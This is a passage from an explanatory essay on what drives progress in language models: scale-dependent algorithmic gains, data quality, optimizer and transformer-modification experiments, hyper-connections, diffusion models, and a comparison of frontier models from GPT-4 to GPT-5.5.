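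The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. Both are well below the 0.18 in the corrected version of Hoffmann's law, partly because exponents vary with the text and how the developer splits it into tokens. The gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is more informative, since both kinds of model used the same text and tokens. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4.

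If we extend these curves to less compute, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM is better. No measurements reach that scale, but Ho and colleagues cite other work in which older architectures beat transformers at small scale. A researcher with little enough compute would have had good reason to reject the transformer.

The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the components that developers changed after 2017 hardly affected the steepness of the curve. This supports Hestness's older finding for most improvements but contradicts it for one very large improvement.

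Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grows with compute, the switch from Kaplan's advice on splitting compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. They extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Moving to a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice contributes a factor of 352, and switching to Hoffmann's advice contributes 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The total is within a factor of seven of the historical estimate, so scale-dependence could explain most of the discrepancy.

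That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest training runs used about 10^17 operations and the curves extend to roughly 100,000 times that much compute. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total across that range.

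The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Whether such tuning can make a losing method win is a separate experimental question. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, because transformers tend to gain more from long passages.

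### Progress relative to what?

When the value of a method depends on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who use the same recipe every year and only increase the compute. The recipe is a transformer with a mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and activates only a few of them for each token. Compared with an LSTM, these models become about 63% more efficient every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly rate of progress is zero.

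Some of the gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to better methods may have come from applying more compute to existing methods, so the 63% does not necessarily reflect a steady flow of new ideas. Epoch AI, whose own researchers produced the original estimate, accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this effect may explain much of the measured gain.

The assumption that a mixture of experts always gives a factor of 2 may be wrong. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained over 300 models to measure how the benefit depends on the design. It used the resulting formula to design a 17.5-billion-parameter model and confirmed that this model was more than 7 times as efficient as its ordinary equivalent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, cites a second study that estimates a factor of 20, and notes that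 the advantage grows with compute in both studies. This suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have found too few scale-dependent changes.

### Same compute, different text

None of these experiments varied the training text, although the choice of data is part of the method. A model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, so researchers compare datasets by test scores instead.

Li and colleagues made a large comparison of this kind in 2024, called DataComp-LM, with compute budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. They reported a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own filtered dataset. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

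In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and his coauthor varied the data and the rest of the method separately. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations at equal compute. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the first dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest dataset came from far larger scrapes of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, for models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

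Patel concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects on the test score explains most of the variation between combinations. But the gains seem to overlap when they are converted into compute. Multiplying them gives 44, while the measured joint improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, from 21.7 to 7.9.

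The ranking of data above architecture might not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, and poor text uses some of it up, while a large model can absorb more of everything. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering helps at small compute budgets but becomes less useful as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. In experiments for *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on filtered text beat models trained on a random selection of the same length on eight tasks. But each model trained on 172 billion tokens picked from a larger supply, so text was not scarce. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, strict filtering means training on the same good pages repeatedly, which can be worse than training on mediocre new ones.

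Better data may therefore be worth less at large scale, while the transformer is worth more. Large current runs use about a million times the compute of Patel's experiment, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is weak evidence of which matters more today. The results also depend on the benchmarks. Training on The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, produced lower scores than training on the much smaller 2019 dataset, probably because the benchmarks mostly test everyday English.

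### Same text, more compute

Other experiments hold the training text fixed and increase compute, which is the situation developers will face if text runs out. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

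With the standard recipe, Kim and colleagues could not get the loss very low, reaching 3.75 at best. They tried spending more compute on a fixed text by repeating it and by enlarging the model. After enough repetitions, the loss on unseen text began to rise because the model was memorising its training text. Enlarging the model tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's scaling law for repeated data doesn't account for these increases, since under it the loss always keeps falling, though ever more slowly.

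Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models always did better, and the loss fell along a power law towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Next they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, had a lower loss than the estimated floor for a single model of any size. The estimated floor drops to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size go to infinity.

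To reach a loss of 3.17 with the standard recipe, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinite models, but the best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried. A single small model can also keep most of the benefit of averaging. When they trained a 300-million-parameter model partly on text that eight averaged models had written, it kept 83% of that benefit.

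The compute-equivalent gain is undefined here because, with 200 million tokens, the standard recipe never reaches a loss of 3.43 however much compute a developer uses. A supporter of scaling could fairly reply that changing weight decay only means adjusting a setting, which developers do whenever they scale up. Averaging separate models is harder to describe that way, but it is also an old and simple technique, so raising the recipe's ceiling took no deep new idea. The experiment is also tiny compared with Chinchilla, which was trained on 7,000 times as much text, and nobody has shown that the same remedies work on trillions of tokens.

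### Scale times method

Credit for progress cannot be divided between compute and methods, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM would need about 8 times as much compute to match a transformer trained on a tiny budget and, by extrapolation, more than a thousand times as much to match one trained on a 2023 budget. Developers gained most of that advantage only because they also bought more compute, and most of the extra compute's value came from having a method that could use it.

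Better methods alone would therefore have achieved little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 operations, all the methods they considered give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of cheaper hardware. A developer in 2012 with every later idea but no more compute could not have built anything like a modern language model.

It is less clear whether scale alone would have been enough. In the fits, the LSTM's loss keeps falling towards the same floor as the transformer's, so these experiments don't show that the LSTM would have stopped improving. But a 3,360-fold efficiency gain means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 operations, about the scale of a large current run, to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that LSTM would also need about 12 trillion tokens, slightly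 more than the estimated supply of high-quality text on the public internet. The transformer would need about 0.2 trillion. The exact numbers depend on the long extrapolation, and the best ratio for an LSTM may be different. Still, an inefficient method uses up text as well as money, and once the text runs out, more compute can make the model worse, as in the work of Kim and colleagues.

The same evidence is more encouraging for a recipe that already scales well. The components that developers changed after 2017 made transformers only 1.33 times more efficient in the small experiments and barely altered the slope. By that measure, a developer who had kept the 2017 design and added data and compute would have lost very little. But compute-equivalent gain measured in small experiments can't capture the value of a component that prevents a failure in a run a million times larger. The Dwarkesh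 Podcast article argues that much research on models has gone into making large runs possible, by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

Reinforcement learning may depend on scale in the same way. Forethought notes that a model that almost never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale but knows of no experiment that measures this cleanly, partly because reinforcement learning comes after many other training stages.

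If methods and scale depend on each other this much, forecasts that treat them as separate sources of growth will be wrong when one slows. Genewein and colleagues, for example, count better algorithms as a separate factor of 3 a year in their estimate of effective compute. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment held compute at small fixed budgets and found a factor of only 1.57 a year, though it left out several kinds of improvement. If compute stopped growing, the factor of 3 would probably shrink too. Forethought agrees that this is the natural reading of the past but is less sure about the future, because each new scale may reward methods that nobody could have found at the previous scale.

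## Controlled experiments: can a weaker method overtake the best one?

Researchers have usually spent years finding learning rates that suit a state-of-the-art method, writing fast code for it and discovering which data it learns from best. A method invented last month has had none of this work, so its first score probably understates what it could achieve. This is the reasoning behind the second claim about forecasts, that one should judge a method by what it could become.

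Researchers can only measure how a method performs today, at budgets they can afford, and extrapolate to what it could become. The claim that a weaker method could overtake the best one is also hard to refute, since supporters of a failed method can always say that it needs more work. To use the claim in a forecast, one needs an early sign that a weak method will improve and some idea of how often weak methods do.

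### A worked example of overtaking

A steeper loss curve may be an early sign that a weaker method will overtake a stronger one. Suppose an established method A and a new method B approach the same loss floor, with scaling exponents of 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B. At 10^20 operations, B's reducible loss is 20% higher than A's. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the ratio of B's reducible loss to A's by 10^−0.02, or about 0.955. The curves cross when (C/10^20)^0.02 = 1.2, which gives C = 1.2^50 × 10^20, or about 9 × 10^23 operations.

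| Compute spent on B | B's reducible loss compared with A's | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20% higher | 1/38 as much |
| 10^22 | 9% higher | 1/6 as much |
| 9 × 10^23 | equal | the same |
| 10^26 | 9% lower | 6.6 times as much |

At 10^20 operations, B wastes 97% of its compute, but that single comparison is badly misleading about 10^26. Someone who compared A and B at 10^19 and 10^21 would see the gap narrow from 26% to 15%, which is a reason to keep working on B. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is a real example of two methods with different slopes.

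But slopes are hard to measure precisely, and the crossing point is very sensitive to them. If the exponents differed by 0.015 instead of 0.020, the curves would cross at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If they differed by 0.025, the curves would cross at about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth as many. These estimates also assume that both curves keep following their power laws far beyond the last measurement.

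*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a newer optimizer catching up in this way. It compares optimizers as training runs get longer relative to model size. AdamW, the long-standing default, generally needs about 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens to match Muon or SOAP, two newer optimizers. ADANA, which is newer still, starts out behind both, but its fitted exponent is larger, and as the runs get longer it catches up with Muon and becomes competitive with SOAP. At least some of these runs used a model with only 51 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether ADANA would do the same in a commercial model.

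### Image recognition: overtaking in both directions

The best-known case of a weaker method overtaking a stronger one comes from image recognition. Convolutional networks, the standard method of the 2010s, slide the same small filters across the whole picture. This builds in the useful assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut each picture into squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. This "vision transformer" has to learn most of what is built into a convolutional network.

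When trained on 1.3 million pictures, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million pictures, it overtook them. The largest version classified 88.6% of test pictures correctly, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and its pre-training took about a quarter as much computing time. A researcher who saw only the smaller experiment would have had good reason to drop the idea, much as an engineer might have dismissed the first turbojets.

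Two years later, convolutional networks caught up. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started with ResNet-50, a design from 2015 that scored 76.1%. Training it with a recipe developed for vision transformers raised its score to 78.8% without changing the architecture. They then modernised the design one step at a time, for instance with larger filters and fewer activation functions. The resulting network, part of a family they called ConvNeXt, scored 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a vision transformer that needed similar compute.

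Nearly half of ConvNeXt's gain over the old ResNet came from the training recipe, so earlier comparisons between new transformers and old convolutional networks partly reflected differences in training recipes. Convolutional networks also had unused potential because much of the tuning researchers had done over the years was out of date.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found something similar for text in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). Several newer designs had reportedly outperformed the LSTM, but when Melis and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the settings of all the models, the standard LSTM did better than the newer designs. Inventors of a method have much more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the baseline, so the first published score for a new method can overstate its advantage. This bias is opposite to the one behind the second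 claim, and one can't tell in advance which is larger.

### Optimizers: advantages that shrink

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues measured how much weak baselines matter when comparing optimizers. Published papers had claimed that various new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but many of those papers had used AdamW with the settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

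They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one separately. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones reached that figure on models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, a model trained with Muon scored no better on benchmarks than one trained with AdamW (67.0% on average, compared with 67.2%). Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If so, the newer method would start ahead and fall behind as models grow, which is the opposite of a weaker method overtaking the best one.

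But when they increased the amount of text instead of the size of the model, the advantage of Muon, SOAP and similar optimizers grew. Muon was best with moderate amounts of text, and SOAP overtook it when there was a lot of text relative to the model's size. Whether a newer method is catching up can therefore depend on which quantity the experimenter increases.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the advantage shrinks with model size. It adjusts the learning rate and weight decay by fixed rules as models get wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer stay about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also adjusted settings with size, using trends fitted to smaller models. They ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to confirm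 that the trends gave good settings for AdamW. If the trends were less accurate for Muon, its advantage would appear to shrink even if it were constant.

Developers have since used Muon at a far larger scale. Wen and colleagues report that Kimi K2's developers trained the model with a variant of Muon. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Muon to train its largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits it with faster and more stable training. A company's choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the company may have had other reasons and changed many other things. But DeepSeek would probably not have risked its largest model on an optimizer that was falling behind in the company's own smaller tests.

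### Most changes to the transformer fail

The examples so far are famous or recent, and people remember the methods that succeeded. Testing every idea on a list of published ones gives a better estimate of the success rate. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) did this with over 40 changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They reimplemented each change in the same code and compared it with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters.

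Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, although their inventors had reported gains. Many of the useful ones were small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Other useful changes came from people who had worked in the same code that Narang and colleagues used for the test. This suggests that a method does better in the code where its inventors developed it, which gives some support to the idea that unfamiliar methods score unfairly low at first.

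Still, this fairly small experiment was good at finding changes that would remain useful in models thousands of times larger. The few winners included SwiGLU (an activation function), RMS normalisation (a simpler way to rescale signals inside the model) and the mixture of experts. By 2026, the first two were part of the standard transformer that researchers used as a baseline, and DeepSeek-V4 used a mixture of experts.

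Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They tested 19 modifications, though they count 20 by including the unmodified baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, and they scored it by its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. To estimate how much scores differ by chance, they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of its average score was about 0.2 percentage points.

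Six of the 19 changes scored better than the baseline by more than luck would easily explain, six scored worse, and seven were indistinguishable from it. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm even if no change has any effect. After a strict correction for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which sets the weakest connections in attention to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the model rescales its signals. When Zhao and colleagues tried HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts.

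The other results at 3 billion parameters were more favorable to new methods than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues retested seven changes at this size that had looked at least slightly helpful in smaller models, including some that had not passed any statistical test. All seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 for the smaller models. They trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have inflated all seven gains. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination that had been indistinguishable from the baseline came first.

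This experiment could hardly have detected a method like B in the worked example. The larger models trained on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, so they used only about 2.5 times as much compute. That increase would reduce B's disadvantage from 20% to 18%. The experiment could show which changes stop working at a slightly larger scale, but its range was too narrow to show which would perform best at a much larger one.

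### Did the fixed recipe hide good methods?

Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every method instead of tuning them separately, except for a few method-specific settings, which they took from the original papers. One objection is that the shared settings suited the baseline, so the experiment measured how well each new method worked with settings that weren't chosen for it. Narang and colleagues, who also kept their settings fixed, replied that a useful change should not be very sensitive to them. They added that if settings were the whole problem, at least a few of the 40 methods should have worked well by chance. Zhao and colleagues argue that separate tuning would bring back the problem they wanted to remove, because a method could then win by being tuned more carefully.

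Wen and colleagues provide evidence for the objection. They found that even similar optimizers needed very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would handicap one of them. A poor value for a single setting often changed which optimizer came first. Optimizers may be more sensitive to such settings than architectures are, but nobody can rule out the same problem in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

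Narang and colleagues tested the objection on one architecture, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, its loss after a short training run was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two did better than the standard settings. The best reached 2.265, closing about three-fifths of the gap. Twenty-five attempts are far fewer than the transformer has had, but a method that needs hundreds of attempts to match the baseline isn't very promising.

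### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections also failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments but later turned out to be useful. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections replace this signal with several parallel streams, usually four. The model learns how each layer reads from the streams and writes its output back, and how the streams mix.

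In the 1.2-billion-parameter experiment, hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2 percentage points, and at 3 billion parameters training broke down. But Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version with two streams. It left out the learned mixing of streams before each layer because their shared code couldn't access a layer's input. They disclose this but still count hyper-connections among the failures in their headline total.

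They also suggest that hyper-connections may help only in much larger models, and they cite DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as a model that used them. But DeepSeek's own report lists hyper-connections as new in V4. Scale is also an unlikely explanation because *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from the full method in a mixture-of-experts model that has 15 billion parameters and uses only about 1 billion for each token. Loss fell from 1.678 to 1.660, and the average score on five benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 55.8. The fall in loss is nearly as large as the gap that the scaling formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, although losses on different texts are only roughly comparable.

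Zhao and colleagues' use of an incomplete version is therefore a likely reason for their result, though Zhang and colleagues also used a different optimizer and a different type of model. The failed test of the simplified method is weak evidence about the full one.

The full method had a weakness too. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models of 27 billion parameters, and with the original hyper-connections the loss suddenly jumped after about 12,000 steps. Each layer multiplies the streams by a table of mixing weights, and these multiplications compound over many layers. In the worst places, they could amplify a signal about 3,000 times.

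Xie and colleagues solved this by requiring all the mixing weights to be zero or positive, and every row and column of the table to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't make the signal grow. Multiplying two such tables gives another of the same kind, so this holds for any number of layers. With this restriction, the 27-billion-parameter model trained stably and ended with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary transformer, though training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek then used the restricted version in its V4 models.

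Zhang and colleagues later found that the restriction also removes most of the benefit of mixing. When they held fixed how layers read and write, unrestricted mixing lowered the loss to 1.660, while restricted mixing left it at 1.678, the same as with no hyper-connections. Learned reading and writing with no mixing also reached 1.660. They therefore dropped mixing, making the method simpler and more efficient. In 30-billion-parameter models, their version scored 63.1 on average, compared with 62.9 for DeepSeek's and 59.3 for an ordinary transformer. Tencent, where Zhao and colleagues work, uses a form of hyper-connections without mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model.

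Hyper-connections support judging a method by what it could become, but they also show how hard that is to do. The original version could outperform the ordinary transformer and still be unusable for a large training run. Xie and colleagues fixed it by changing the design, so even researchers who carefully tuned the original might have rejected it. This is also only one case, discussed because it succeeded, so it does not tell us how many of the other failures on the list could be rescued in the same way.

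It is still unclear whether attention residuals, a different way to combine the outputs of earlier layers, improve models. Zhao and colleagues found that the method lowered the average score by about 6 percentage points, even though they had checked their code line by line against the original paper. The developers of Kimi, who invented the method, report gains in much larger mixture-of-experts models. Scale, the training recipe or the type of model could explain the difference.

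### Hardware favours the established method

Hardware, like training settings, has been adapted to the transformer. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks had to wait decades until graphics chips, developed for video games, made them fast enough. Most of a transformer's computation is large matrix multiplications, which these chips perform very efficiently. Chip makers now design new chips with transformers in mind, so a method that needs a different kind of calculation starts further behind than it would have ten years ago.

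Hyper-connections illustrate this on a small scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek's version adds less than 1% to the number of operations but 7 to 27% to the training time, because the chips must repeatedly move the extra streams in and out of memory. At the largest width they tested, their own simpler version took 22.5% longer with ordinary code but 2.4% longer with code written specially for it. Judging the method by its first implementation would therefore have overstated the necessary overhead almost tenfold. Compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it does not include this extra time.

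Hardware can also change which method appears best. A 2025 comparison by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two optimizers that Wen and colleagues would rank below it or did not test. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They used 128 chips, which work efficiently only with large batches, while Semenov and colleagues appear to have used between one and eight, which favour small batches. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which gives an advantage to optimizers that average out noise.

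### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models depart further from current practice than any of these changes. A standard language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, whereas a diffusion language model starts with most or all of the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. It can still use a transformer, but it has a different training objective.

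Masked diffusion models are clearly worse than standard language models by the usual measure, the loss reached with a given amount of compute. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and that the loss of both kinds of model fell at a similar rate as compute grew. If the rates are the same, adding compute to both will never let the diffusion model catch up.

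That comparison assumes plenty of new text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, kept the text fixed and repeated it. A standard model gets the same prediction task each time it trains on a passage, while a diffusion model gets a new one because different words are hidden. They found that for diffusion models, repeated text stayed nearly as useful as new text for up to about 100 passes, compared with about four for standard models. With enough compute and too little text, the diffusion model overtook the standard one.

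The result depends on how well the standard model uses repeated text. Kim and colleagues showed that it uses repeated text much better when trained with far stronger weight decay than usual, so a fair comparison would need to include a standard model trained that way. Even so, diffusion models show that a method's potential depends on what is scarce. A developer short of compute should reject a method that needs 16 times as much, but one who has run out of text might still use it.

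### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a complete version of the new method, preferably one its inventors have checked. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 of the methods they tested, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The experimenter would then tune the new method and the established one with equal effort, and retune both as the models grow. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes that an optimizer's advantage can disappear when its settings don't scale properly, in which case the measured slope reflects the settings more than the method.

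The models would have to span at least a hundredfold range of compute, because small differences in slope are hard to measure over a narrower one. Model size and the amount of text should vary separately, since Wen and colleagues found they had opposite effects on the newer optimizers' advantage. Every run would also have to finish. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and during this phase the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may not be ahead at the end.

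Measuring loss alone would not be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a version of attention that used a different function to weigh earlier words had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower. It was almost unable to predict the last word of a passage when the answer depended on finding one particular earlier word. The experimenter would also have to repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance, correct for the number of methods tested, and record training time as well as the number of operations.

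Such a test is expensive. Wen and colleagues used models far smaller than commercial ones, and could still afford to tune every optimizer only up to about half a billion parameters. The companies that could pay for a larger test have already built their products around the transformer. A promising method may therefore go untested at the scale where it would overtake the current best one, so the absence of a proven successor is only weak evidence that none exists.

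A fair test would also be limited to the version of a method that exists at the time. Researchers could have fitted a precise slope to the original hyper-connections and still not foreseen that restricting the mixing weights would make them stable, or that removing the mixing would work just as well.

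## Frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2026: what drove the gains

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies that build the largest models changed the compute, the training text, the training stages and the software around the model, often all at once, and several stopped disclosing how much compute they used. This makes the effect of each change hard to isolate, but comparing the released models is still informative because the mix of changes varied. One well-known model relied mainly on a larger pre-training run, while others improved a great deal with little extra training compute.

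Most benchmarks are too easy or too hard to cover the whole period, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability*, an essay on such measures, compares the index to IQ and notes that the size of its intervals depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points at the top may not be the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom. The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the comparisons of compute are third-party estimates.

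| Model | Release | ECI | Main known or estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | starting point |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | reinforcement learning and long reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | about 10 times GPT-4's pre-training compute |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | about 10 times o1's reinforcement learning compute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | probably less training compute than GPT-4.5 |
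| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | undisclosed |

### GPT-4.5, the large run that disappointed

The best score on the index rose slowly for more than a year after GPT-4, reaching only 130.0 in June 2024. In November 2024, press reports quoted insiders who said that larger pre-training runs at OpenAI and its competitors were improving models less than they had hoped. Outsiders could check this when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three months later. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was large enough. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times its price for GPT-4o.

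GPT-4.5 scored higher than any earlier model without a reasoning stage, and about 8 points above the latest GPT-4o. But o1 had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 two months earlier. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been a commercial disaster. Headlines said scaling was dead.

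Customers compare a model with its competitors, so a poor reception doesn't show that the extra compute achieved less than the scaling formulas predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to check whether it did, using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, which left little time for methods to improve between them. The blogger used the relation between their compute and benchmark scores to predict what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat that prediction.

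This is good evidence that larger pre-training runs still helped, but weaker evidence that returns to compute had held up, because GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came out two years apart and OpenAI's methods presumably improved in between. A model with ten times the compute and better methods should do clearly better than a trend line based on compute alone would predict.

### The turn to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Models like o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their training adds a reinforcement learning stage that uses problems with answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This approach also makes it useful to increase test-time compute, the compute used to produce an answer.

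DeepSeek provides the closest thing to a clean comparison. It built its reasoning model R1 by further training V3's base model, so both share the same pre-training run. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later, a gain of 6.6 points, which is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. But R1 writes much longer answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new training from that of the extra test-time compute.

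GPT-5 probably reversed the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the reversal with illustrative arithmetic. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. If the new reasoning techniques let a model do equally well with a tenth of the pre-training, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI stresses that the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

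OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would have been a very informative experiment. Epoch AI thinks it chose not to because reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and more experiments, OpenAI lacked enough suitable training problems, and it was under pressure from competitors. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that testers he trusted generally considered it an "incremental improvement". They were comparing it with o3, which it beat by only 3 points on the index.

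GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of them, o3, beat GPT-4 by 21 points on the index, while GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's training compute, beat it by 11. Much of the improvement in this period must therefore have come from better methods or more test-time compute rather than larger training runs.

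### The large pre-training runs of 2026

Epoch AI expected the pause in training compute growth to be short. It estimated that companies could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months for only about another year, while it was still a small part of the total. After that, further growth would require larger training runs again.

In early 2026 rumours spread about an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI released it on 23 April as GPT-5.5, that it was trained on Nvidia chips, and that it matched its predecessor's speed, but gives no figure for compute. Outsiders claimed that Spud came from a much larger pre-training run, but they inferred this from the chips and data centres OpenAI had available. Some of them expected it to be as large as Anthropic's Mythos models, whose size is also guesswork, but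 gave up that idea when they saw GPT-5.5.

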